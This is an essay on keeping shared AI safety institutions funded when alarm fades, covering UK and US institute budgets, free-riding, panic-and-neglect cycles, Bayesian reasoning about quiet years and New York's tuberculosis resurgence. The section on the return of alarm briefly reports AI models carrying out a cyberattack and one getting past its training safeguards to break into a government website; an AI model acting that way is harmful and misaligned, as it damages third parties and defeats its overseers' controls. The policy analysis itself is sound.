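# Keeping shared AI safety institutions funded and cooperating when the perceived threat declines

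## The shared institutions and how they are paid for

Shared safety infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the evaluation suites, incident databases and monitoring networks that several governments, companies or institutes use and none owns alone. Most of the governmental part dates from 2023 and 2024, after the sudden success of ChatGPT had made ministers and the public anxious about what such systems might do. Perceived threat, meaning how dangerous funders and the public believe something to be, can rise or fall while the actual danger stays the same, and a publicly funded institution's budget may follow the perception rather than the danger. The people who run or fund these institutions therefore have to plan for years when few voters or ministers are worried. AI has been through only part of one such period, but global health agencies and other long-running joint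 programmes have been through several.

### Tests, records and networks

A joint evaluation suite is a common set of tests, with the software and rules for running them, that several bodies use to measure AI systems. The nearest thing to one among governments is the evaluation work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes that test advanced models. So far the members' agreements have mostly been about method. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 post by Britain's AI Security Institute, which coordinates the network, reports agreement that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, include estimates of uncertainty, and consider how a system performs in different languages and cultures.

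The members completed their first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings under which a model produces its answers, the scoring of those answers, and elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give. Two institutes that put different amounts of effort into elicitation can get different results from the same model and not know whether the model or the method explains the gap. Common guidance narrows that gap, but it is less than a joint test suite because each institute can follow it and still run its own tests.

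An incident database is a record of harms and near misses, maintained so that others can learn from them. Current examples include the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems, and a monitor with a similar purpose run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Entries recorded in the same way over a long period can also show whether a kind of failure is becoming more common, although a change in reporting habits can produce the same pattern.

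A monitoring network is a group of bodies that watch for the same danger by agreed methods and report to one another. The International Network is an example. Its ten members are the European Union and nine countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. They tend to meet alongside larger events, such as the machine-learning conferences in San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026, and they divide the writing among themselves. For the Seoul meeting, the Singaporean institute wrote about testing whole systems as well as the models inside them, the Canadian institute about what evaluators should disclose, and the French institute about what to do first when money and time are short. All of this work concerns how to measure, and the network would be closer to the disease-surveillance networks it resembles in form if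 its members also regularly reported their findings to one another.

The network's public announcements contain no figure for a common budget. In effect, it relies on the budgets of the national institutes, which each government funds for its own reasons and on its own timetable. The British institute coordinates the network.

### Why each user is tempted to let others pay

Economists call a good public if it is hard to keep anyone from using it and one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues set out the usual classification of goods in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. An oil reserve is a private good because its owners can keep others out and each barrel can be burned only once. Ocean fish are a common good because anyone may catch them and every catch leaves fewer. Academic journals are a club good because any number of subscribers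 can read them and the publisher can exclude everyone else. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are public goods.

Much of what the institutions produce is like a stable climate, in that those who don't pay for it still benefit. A government that paid nothing towards the guidance from Seoul can download it, and a company can learn from an incident that somebody else recorded. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets under-provide safety because a company pays the whole cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit. Governments are likewise tempted to leave the funding to one another, which economists call free-riding.

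A shared institution can lose its funding when alarm fades, even if its users still value it at more than it costs. Suppose an institution costs £10 million a year and has ten users. Nine value its work at £3 million a year each, and the tenth, a large country with more at stake, values it at £12 million. None of the nine would pay the whole bill, but the large country would, since it gains £2 million even if nobody else contributes. Now suppose the perceived threat falls by a third, though the actual danger may not have changed, and the valuations fall with it. The large country then values the work at £8 million and the others at £2 million each. The institution is still worth £26 million a year to its users, well over twice its cost, but no single user has a reason to pay for it alone, so it closes unless they agree to share the bill.

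Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors like the large country in this example, with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever the others do. They caution that a great power that provides safety on its own may write the standards to suit itself, and that powers that act without coordination may push one another into a race that undoes some of the benefit.

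Some of the work is closer to a club good. In its paper for the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as test data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Publishing such data could help someone cause harm. It could also spoil the test, because developers may train a model on the questions, and a good score would then mean little. Institutes therefore have to keep this material closed, and whoever controls it can in principle limit access to those who pay. How far a shared institution can do this depends on which material its members decide to keep closed.

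The costs recur for as long as companies keep releasing new systems, because each test result describes only the model that was tested. The network's next guidance will be about agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Its members say they have not settled how best to test whole agent systems. An incident database needs people to find, check and classify new reports if it is to stay current. Staff are also expensive. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in private companies. He hoped to recruit them for "tours of duty". An institution that relies on short tours has to find and train replacements every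 few years, even when the news is calm.

### From founding to the cooling of 2025

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the founding of the AI safety institutes to the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when a prominent open letter called for a pause in training more capable systems and OpenAI's chief executive warned of human extinction. Early in 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the UK AI Safety Institute. The United States launched its own institute in November 2023, and Japan, Canada and South Korea said they would follow. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as its members first called it, began in November 2024.

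Within three months the tone had changed. Leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 talked mainly about investment, and the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety". A few days later, on 14 February, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. *UK AI Security Institute established* (ADS, 2025) says the new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) called the change a "reset", while Kyle, quoted by DIGIT, insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Kyle's claim was not quite accurate, because, as Kraus points out, the institute also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the government had promised in 2023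 that it would study bias and misinformation.

The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that administration officials explained the removal of "safety" from the name as a shift towards innovation and standards. In the same month, the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, issued a statement on AI that, according to Kraus, did not contain the word "safety". The UK government's press release of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, announced the network's present name, which also omits "safety", and the United Kingdom's role as coordinator. The network kept its ten members. A name alone cannot show whether such renaming adapts an institution to its time or starts to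 pull it away from its purpose.

Kraus attributes much of the cooling, but not all of it, to the change of government in Washington. France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before the American election, when it had a promising AI company to protect. Competition with China, lobbying, and the growing commercial success of AI products also contributed. He also lists work that continued through the period, including tests that several institutes ran together, a memorandum between the Canadian and British institutes, and the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence with British government backing. His case for a retreat rests largely on summit statements, names, lapsed pledges, and laws that governments withdrew or delayed, whereas budgets suggest a less dramatic change.

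### Budgets beside names

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | Early 2023, as a taskforce with £100m | November 2023 |
| Name since 2025 | AI Security Institute (February) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June) |
| Budget, 2025 | £66m (2025/26) | $10m (fiscal 2025) |
| Budget, 2026 | £60m (2026/27) | $10m (fiscal 2026) |
| Plans | £60m a year to 2029/30, and a further £120m over an unstated period | $20m a year in a bill before the House |

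Ministers founded the British institute to study the dangers of AI. In June 2025, four months after "safety" was dropped from its name, the government gave it £240 million in the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departmental budgets several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the sum was part of £2 billion for a plan to expand the use of AI.

The institute's budget is about £66 million only for 2025/26, though press reports often give that as its annual budget, as Mint did in September 2026. DSIT's research and development plans to 2029/30 list £66 million once and then £60 million in each of the next four years. The department's total of £240 million covers 2026/27 to 2029/30, so the £66 million belongs to the year before. The plan therefore cut the budget by about 9 per cent in cash and then held it flat, so inflation would reduce its real value.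 The same table shows the National Measurement System, a much older programme that maintains the country's measurement standards, rising from £130 million to £145 million over those years. British funding did not collapse when the language cooled, and it is fair to say that the two moved separately, but the settlement was a little less generous than the £240 million total suggests.

American funding has changed even less. FedScoop puts CAISI's funding at $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two years before, although both the president and the centre's name changed in that time. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The official figures imply a wider funding gap, because the British institute's £60 million is worth more than six times CAISI's $10 million.

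The centre's position weakened even though its budget stayed level. Transformer reports that the White House removed the centre's newly chosen head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre kept testing, but it had little influence on the government's decisions about particular models that summer. The appropriation alone is therefore not enough to judge the health of such an institution.

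The centre's budget is small for the interest Congress has shown in it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of the House, sponsored a bill to establish the centre permanently in law, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that sum in committee, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre would require.

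The signals from Congress conflict. In May 2026 the House appropriations committee considered a bill that would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent body, around $1 billion, $160 million less than in 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026). That cut of roughly 14 per cent need not fall evenly on every office. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses support for AI research at NIST, among other priorities. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), drawing on the Congressional Research Service, reports that Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills by 1 October, when the new fiscal year began, and that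 a stopgap law was funding military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. If similar terms apply to the Commerce Department, CAISI has continued to receive about $10 million a year.

### The return of alarm

By then the mood had changed again. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Obernolte told the House hearing that the episode "underscores the urgency" of CAISI's mission. Models from Anthropic, another leading developer, were also involved in security incidents during testing. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and broken into an Australian government website for health statistics. On 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming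 language that much of the web runs on. The AFP news agency reported this two days later in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

On the same day, the British government promised the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million, equal to half of its four-year settlement. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists testing new systems and developing technical standards among the purposes, but does not give the period over which the institute will receive the money. Spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would raise the budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. The Chancellor confirmed the sum in his Budget, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) notes another £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents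 go out of control. The unit's running costs will also have to be met when interest fades.

Washington's first response was to create a new body. President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to report on AI risks and standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its charter reportedly covers whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her worry is reasonable, since a later announcement can end anything a president sets up by announcement.

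The period of low attention lasted about seventeen months, from the Paris summit in February 2025 to the OpenAI disclosure in July 2026. Early in that period, the British government fixed its institute's budget to 2029/30, so ministers did not have to revisit it while attention was low. The American centre's appropriation was so small that it had little room to fall, and the proposed cut to its parent body was still unresolved when concern rose again. The field has not yet gone through a full decline, in which attention stays low for two or three budget rounds, so the evidence on how shared institutions fare in one must come mostly from older programmes in other fields.

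## Telling a fall in danger from a fall in attention

When support for a shared institution declines in quiet years, the people responsible for it need to know why, because the right response depends on the cause. The danger may have fallen, or it may be as great as before but hidden because prevention is working. Attention may have moved to something else. Or the institution may have suffered a payer shock, a loss of funding caused by events at the funder and unrelated to the danger or how people perceive it.

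| Cause | Sign that sets it apart | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The danger has fallen | Near misses and failed tests decline even where safeguards are weak or absent, and reporting has not slackened | Reduce the work, and consider closing |
| Prevention is working | Serious incidents are rare, but safeguards still stop near misses and unprotected systems still fail tests | Keep paying, and publish what the safeguards stopped |
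| Attention has moved on | News coverage and ministers' interest fall while near misses and test results stay where they were | Move to funding that does not depend on the news |
| A payer shock has struck | One funder cuts many unrelated programmes at once while other funders keep paying | Find bridging money and new payers |

A decline can have several causes at once. The cooling of 2025 looks mostly like a shift of attention, because Kraus attributed it to political and commercial causes, not to any measured change in the danger. The loss of a major funder is easier to recognise. For example, the global measles laboratory network lost its American funding in 2025, although measles was no less infectious.

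### Why money follows alarm

Public health specialists call the usual pattern "panic and neglect." The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness' *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* describes governments that spend heavily on a serious outbreak and stop funding preparedness once news coverage fades. The World Bank set up the group in November 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and announced the report in May 2017 in *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic*.

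After an outbreak, the neglect sets in during ordinary budget rounds, when preparedness competes with health programmes whose results are quicker and easier to see. Peter Sands, who chaired the group, wrote in the report's preface that "the mark of success is that nothing happens", which makes it hard for a minister to defend the budget. He added on a World Bank blog that money to respond to an outbreak is always easier to find than money to stop one. Yet the group estimated that better preparedness might cost less than $1 per person per year in countries whose health systems already work reasonably well.

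Price-Smith and Porreca proposed a psychological explanation in 2016, which they called the fear-apathy cycle. In their account, people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example (the availability heuristic), and tend to treat a frightening possibility as either certain or not worth thinking about. Before an epidemic, officials remember recent mild outbreaks and assume the next one will be mild too. When it proves worse, they picture the most extreme outcome and may overreact. Afterwards the memory fades and they go back to assuming the best.

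Price-Smith and Porreca tested whether attention moved like this by counting newspaper articles from 1995 to 2015. They found 801 about the respiratory disease SARS in 2003 and 2004, and 11 in 2005. For Ebola they found 19 before February 2014 and 972 after it. Academic publications rose and fell in a similar way, though less sharply. The counts show a cycle in the press and in research, but Price-Smith and Porreca cautioned that they had not shown the same cycle in political decisions. They did note that the SARS outbreak led governments to revise the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the spread of disease, while rich countries sent little extra money to help poorer ones detect outbreaks. The revised rules remained in place after the alarm had faded.

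The oldest of these accounts is not about disease at all. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the American public's sense of crisis reflects a cycle of growing interest and then boredom more than it reflects changes in real conditions. His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public has not noticed it.
2. The public discovers it with alarm, and is enthusiastic about solving it.
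3. People realise what real progress would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem enters what Cahn, summarising the model, calls "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

Downs argues that attention declines partly because people learn how much they would have to give up to solve the problem, a reason the health accounts mostly lack. France's turn against strict AI rules once it had a company of its own to protect fits his description well.

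*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested part of Downs's model and found that the busiest periods of organisational activity came at the peak of public concern or just after it. An institution founded at such a time will probably face its first renewal when interest is already falling. Critics of Downs have argued that his model has too many stages and overlooks how new institutions can themselves sustain attention.

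These accounts explain why support might fall while the danger stays the same, but they can't show that this has happened in a particular case. A director who blames every cut on panic and neglect assumes that the danger is still there, but a sceptical funder wants to know whether it is.

### When success looks like waste

Successful prevention removes the most visible evidence that it was needed, a problem often called the preparedness paradox. People fund protection because they fear a disaster, and when the protection works and no disaster comes, they conclude that they were wrong to be afraid. If they then stop funding it, the danger returns, as malaria has in many places where governments cut back control programmes.

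Fox, who studies the politics of health policy, described this in 2020 when she applied the fear-apathy cycle to Covid-19. SARS and the related disease MERS did not become pandemics, partly because health workers worked hard to contain them. Many people remembered the episodes as overreactions, which may have encouraged them to expect little harm from the new virus. She also pointed to evidence that swine flu, another supposed false alarm, may have killed more people than was thought.

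A lower forecast of danger can be followed within weeks by a loosening of the precautions it depends on. Early projections for the United States put deaths from Covid-19 at between 100,000 and 240,000 even with strict social distancing. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation then lowered its projection to about 60,000 deaths by early August 2020. President Trump and many state governors suggested reopening the economy sooner, restrictions began to ease, and the modellers raised their figure to 135,000. The lower projection had assumed that people would keep distancing. Some of the initial drop in projected deaths may also have come from errors in the early models, and it is hard to tell from the death count alone how much was due to prevention.

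### What voters reward

If voters noticed and rewarded prevention, politicians would have a reason to keep paying for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for such a reward in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They combined the results in almost every county with records of disaster damage and of federal spending in the three years before each vote. The spending included both disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. Their statistical model compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so that a county's usual loyalties or an unpopular president would not distort the result.

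Relief spending won votes for the president's party, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Increasing relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county raised the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly sixteen times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

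Preparedness was nevertheless the better investment at the margin Healy and Malhotra could measure. They estimated that $1 spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over its whole life, assuming a 4 per cent interest rate and protection that wears out at 6 per cent a year. These figures are quite uncertain. The standard error implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle estimate. Governments also probably start with the most urgent projects, so the next dollar would prevent less damage than the average one did.

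Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief only when it reached individuals as direct payments, and did not reward collective relief such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for institutions that produce a public good such as an evaluation suite, which gives no one a direct payment. They also found little sign that spending just before an election mattered more, or that voters noticed larger preparedness projects. They listed the preparedness paradox as a possible explanation, since voters cannot observe the damage the spending prevented, but did not test it.

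Votes are also an imperfect guide to what people want, because someone may approve of flood control and never learn that the government has paid for it. Personal experience of disasters does not seem to increase support for preparedness much. In surveys, Americans in fire-prone parts of Northern California and on hurricane coasts have been no more willing to back preparedness spending than people with little exposure to disasters.

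One disaster-preparedness programme may have won votes. In the late 1990s the federal government ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 points better in the counties that took part than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. People in the field credited the programme with limiting the damage.

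A disaster can increase public support for prevention, but that support may not last. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began a project to strengthen the levees around New Orleans. Officials moved its completion date from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so it was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30 per cent of the city's residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters chose flood protection as the top concern. The two polls asked different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller than it looks.

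### How much quiet years prove

Suppose the chance of a serious AI incident is either 10 per cent or 2 per cent a year, and nobody knows which. The probability of five years in a row without an incident is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, at the higher rate and 0.98⁵, or 90 per cent, at the lower rate. Five years without an incident are therefore more likely than not at either rate.

A funder who began with even odds between the two rates can use Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence. After five quiet years, the probability of the lower rate is 90 divided by the sum of 90 and 59, or about 60 per cent. The funder's estimate of the chance of an incident in the coming year should fall from 6 per cent, midway between the two rates, to about 5.2 per cent. If the right budget were proportional to that chance, this would justify a cut of about 14 per cent. The funder would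 need 26 quiet years to become 90 per cent confident in the lower rate. A single serious incident in the sixth year would reduce its confidence from 60 per cent to about 23 per cent.

Prevention makes it harder to tell whether the danger has fallen. One funder might believe that the risk of a disaster is 2 per cent a year and that the institution does nothing to reduce it. Another might believe that the institution reduces the risk from 10 per cent a year to 2 per cent. Both would expect five years without a disaster with the same probability, 90 per cent. No number of quiet years could settle their disagreement, so they need other evidence.

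### What to count instead

Near misses are more informative than serious incidents because there are more of them. Suppose ten occur for every serious incident, so that they average one a year at the higher rate and one every five years at the lower. If near misses happen independently and people report them all, the probability of seeing no more than one in five years is about 4 per cent at the higher rate and 74 per cent at the lower. A funder who starts at even odds and sees one or none can be about 95 per cent confident in the lower rate, compared with 60 per cent after five years without a serious incident.

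Why a near miss did no harm also matters. If monitoring staff or a safeguard prevented harm in most cases, the danger is still present and prevention is working. If the number of attempts and failures has itself fallen, the danger may really be lower. But reports can also become rarer because staff have left or companies have lost interest, and a fall in attention would then look like a fall in danger. An institution can check by commissioning an audit of a sample of companies or systems each year and comparing the findings with what the companies reported.

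Evaluators can distinguish working prevention from a lower danger by testing the same model with its safeguards on and off. If the model behaves dangerously only with them off, the safeguards are needed. If new models stop behaving dangerously even without safeguards, funders have a much better reason to spend less. The comparison is valid only if evaluators try equally hard to elicit dangerous behavior in every test and the questions have stayed secret.

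Governments already have a partial equivalent in health, the Joint External Evaluation, which the World Health Organization launched in 2016. The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness based its plan on it. A country assesses itself in 19 areas and outside experts review the result, so governments can find weak defences before an epidemic. The evaluation measures protection but not danger, so a funder would also need evidence about the level of danger.

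How strongly a quiet period suggests safety depends on how much people used AI systems during it and how capable those systems were. If use doubles every year, more than half of five years' use falls in the last year. Five calm years then contain less than two years' worth of experience at the current scale, and perhaps only a few months' experience of the newest systems. A record from weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones. But if the number of incidents stays level while use grows sixteenfold, the risk per use has fallen a great deal. The total harm has not fallen, though, and public budgets usually have to deal with the total.

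### When the forecasts keep failing

Payers sometimes have a good reason to lower their estimate of the danger. If the people asking for money repeatedly predict that great danger is near, and it repeatedly fails to arrive, their next prediction deserves less trust. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe in each two-year period and a sceptic gives 10 per cent. A payer who starts out trusting them equally should, after one period without a catastrophe, put 36 per cent on the forecaster being right. After three such periods, it should be about 15 per cent. The higher the probability a forecaster gives, the faster quiet periods should reduce trust in the forecast. Constant alarm can also wear people down until they stop reacting to any warning, as Fox noted in the case of disease.

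*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, takes this objection seriously. The author proposed pausing in January 2028 to reconsider the focus on doom if the situation still felt much as it did in 2025. The post compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction investors give in advance to sell a share if its price falls to a chosen level, because they may not think clearly later. The author suspected that private distress was making some people see the danger as worse than it was, and that people would replace each missed date with a new one. The post offers this as a possibility and accepts that there is a real problem with AI.

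The author had in mind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, in which AI systems become superhuman within a few years. If its events did not happen, its supporters could say that the warning had prevented them. The preparedness paradox would then make the forecast impossible to disprove. A health agency can at least point to the patients it isolated and the contacts it traced, and a forecaster who claims to have prevented something should have to provide similar evidence.

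Many readers objected to the date. One replied that most of the people he knew with fairly short forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, and that about 80 per cent of recorded predictions would be consistent with an uneventful 2028. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because he expected growth in computing power, and progress with it, to slow around 2030. A third pointed out that a delay is evidence about when very capable AI will arrive, but hardly evidence about how dangerous it will be. An exchange in the comments suggests that the author eventually gave up the original proposal.

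Even the people closest to *AI 2027* disagreed about whether its timeline matched anyone's expectations. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, says that as far as its author knew, nobody involved expected events to move as fast as they do in the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he had thought the timeline was that short, though his estimate had since moved to a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2028. He also pointed to a footnote on the scenario's front page that gave somewhat longer median forecasts. A forecaster can consistently think that 2027 is the most likely year and that the event will probably come later. But most readers will remember only the year in the title, and the funders among them may feel misled when it passes.

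The incidents since July 2026 make it unlikely that January 2028 will feel like mid-2025, although they do not confirm any particular forecast of catastrophe. Agreeing on a test in advance is still a good idea. Forecasters would have to give probabilities for several dates. A payer would judge the forecasts it relied on when it agreed to pay, which may not be the most famous ones. Forecasters would also have to say beforehand which precautions would lower their estimates. If nobody took those precautions, they could not claim that the warning had worked.

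For a shared institution, the test should use evidence that accumulates faster than catastrophes do. Members of a monitoring network could write down how many near misses they expect over the next three years for a given amount of use, and what share of new models they expect to fail the common tests with safeguards off. If both figures were less than half of what they expected, and an outside audit found that reporting had stayed reliable, they would reduce their contributions by an amount chosen in advance. If the figures held steady, a member could still leave for other reasons, but it could not honestly say that the danger had passed.

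## What is lost when upkeep is cut

Funders lose little by cutting a shared institution's budget when the danger really has fallen, but if they have only stopped worrying, the loss depends on how fast the institution's work decays and how much of it money can later restore. Governments have a long record of such cuts in public health, where they have often run down programmes against diseases that had become rare but had not gone away.

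### Tuberculosis in New York

Tuberculosis is a bacterial disease, usually of the lungs, that spreads through the air. Drugs can cure it if a patient takes several of them together for months. According to *Drug resistance reversal*, a review of successful campaigns against resistant infections, interruptions in treatment lead to strains that the drugs no longer kill. A tuberculosis programme therefore spends much of its effort finding patients who have stopped coming for treatment, making sure they take their pills, and testing the people around them.

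According to *The U-shaped Curve of Concern* (Reichman, 1991), an editorial in a respiratory medicine journal, New York City spent $40 million a year on tuberculosis between 1968 and 1973. By 1978, after a fiscal crisis, it spent $23 million to $25 million. That is a cut of about 40 per cent, but nearer 60 per cent after inflation, because American consumer prices rose by almost half between 1973 and 1978.

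Other funders withdrew too. In 1979 New York State ended the contract under which it had paid for half of the programme. Direct federal support for the city fell from $1.4 million in 1979 to $283,000 in 1980. The federal government had already replaced its national tuberculosis grants, worth over $20 million in 1969, with general grants that states could spend on other health priorities. Congress later revived the dedicated grants, but in 1991 it appropriated only $9.1 million of the $36 million it had authorised.

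Cases did not rise at once. Fujiwara and Frieden, who had each directed the city's programme, wrote in *TB Notes* (2000), a newsletter from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that the city reported its fewest cases in 1978. Anyone who judged the cuts by that year's count would have thought them harmless. The annual count then nearly tripled, and *Control of tuberculosis in large cities in developed countries* puts the peak at 3,811 cases in 1992.

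Brudney and Dobkin (1991), in *Resurgent tuberculosis in New York City*, describe how patients fared under the weakened system. They followed 224 people with tuberculosis who were admitted to a large public hospital in the first nine months of 1988. The hospital discharged 178 of them on treatment, and 159 of those dropped out of follow-up before completing treatment. Within a year, 48 of the 178 were back in hospital with confirmed active disease. Doctors discharged 40 of them on treatment again, and at least 35 dropped out of follow-up again.

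That hospital's results were much worse than the city's as a whole. Hayward and Coker (2000), in *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London*, report that 40 per cent of patients across New York did not complete treatment in 1989, while Fujiwara and Frieden put the figure at more than half. Either way, a great many patients were only partly treated. In a 1991 survey, 19 per cent of the city's tuberculosis cultures were resistant to both main drugs, compared with about 3 per cent in 1984. Half of the patients with positive cultures had been treated before.

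Reichman called this kind of sequence the "U-shaped curve of concern", a phrase he traced to a paper he gave in 1972, before most of New York's cuts. As a health programme's results improve, the need for it seems less pressing. Funders then withdraw the resources that produced the improvement, and the disease returns, so a graph of the case rate over time looks like the letter U. The curve adds a timescale to the preparedness paradox. In New York, 14 years passed between the lowest count and the peak.

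Expert warnings did little to shorten the delay. Panels and task forces issued recommendations while the tuberculosis programme kept losing funding, and Hayward and Coker say that the city recognised the need for action in 1987 but had no clear plan in place until 1992. Poor data contributed to the delay. Early in the epidemic, the city did not routinely collect information on drug resistance, HIV, patients' countries of origin or whether they had finished treatment, and people wrongly assumed that tuberculosis was an immigrant problem. Hayward and Coker do not blame the cuts for these gaps, but a programme that saves money by collecting less data will find it harder to see the effects of the cut. Fujiwara and Frieden quote a long-serving employee who said of the yearly rise in cases, "We thought that's just the way it was."

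### The billion-dollar figure

Hayward and Coker report that New York's tuberculosis epidemic had cost more than $1 billion by 1995, citing *Tuberculosis in New York City* (Frieden, Fujiwara and colleagues, 1995), a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Campaigners often present this figure as the cost of undoing the damage done by the cuts, but the cost of the epidemic is not the same as the price of rebuilding the programme. A 2018 briefing from Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, also titled *Tuberculosis in New York City*, repeated the campaigners' claim without a source when it asked the city for another $6.3 million a year.

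Others have used the number differently. Julie Gerberding, then head of the CDC, gave it as the estimated cost of controlling drug-resistant tuberculosis in New York, as quoted in the trade newsletter article *XDR TB it's not only extensive it's expensive*. *Access to effective TB treatment a human right, countries declare* (Sibbald, 2000) reported a World Health Organization statement that resistant strains had cost the city over $1 billion. Freudenberg, Fahs and colleagues give a much larger estimate of more than $50 billion, but it includes the cost of controlling HIV and homicide, which they think the budget decisions of the 1975 fiscal crisis also contributed to.

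The $1 billion figure is most safely read as a rough estimate of what the epidemic cost. The programme itself cost much less. City Journal's *Asbestos and TB* reports that the city's annual tuberculosis budget rose to $40 million in 1993, the same as twenty years earlier before adjusting for inflation. The $1 billion is still far more than the $15 million to $17 million a year that the cuts saved. But the cuts were not the only cause of the epidemic, so only the part of the cost they caused can fairly be compared with the savings.

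### HIV and homelessness as rival causes

Tuberculosis would probably have increased in New York in the 1980s even if the city had kept its old budget. HIV weakens the immune system, which makes people who carry the tuberculosis bacterium more likely to fall ill. About half of Brudney and Dobkin's patients had HIV, and 68 per cent were homeless or had unstable housing. Hayward and Coker say that homeless people accounted for up to a quarter of the city's cases by 1992, and that drug-resistant disease multiplied mainly because it spread among hospital patients with HIV. Tuberculosis also increased across the United States in these years. *Essential Components of a Public Health Tuberculosis Prevention, Control, and Elimination Program*, a set of American recommendations, lists HIV, immigration, poor infection control and reduced funding among the causes.

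There is still good evidence that the weakened programme made things worse. Brudney and Dobkin found that homeless and alcoholic patients were more likely to drop out of treatment, but patients with AIDS or a related condition were less likely to. So although HIV helps to explain why so many people became ill, it does not explain why so many of them failed to complete treatment.

Cases fell during the recovery even though HIV and homelessness persisted. Frieden and colleagues found that reported tuberculosis cases fell by 21 per cent between 1992 and 1994, and by more than 20 per cent among homeless people and people known to have HIV. Over the same period, the number of patients in directly observed therapy, in which a health worker watches them take their medicine, rose from fewer than 100 to nearly 1,300. Cases increased among elderly and foreign-born residents, who had probably caught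 the infection many years earlier, so better treatment of current patients could not have protected them. We would expect this pattern if the programme was stopping new infections. Fujiwara and Frieden report that cases resistant to both main drugs fell from 441 in 1992 to 38 in 1998.

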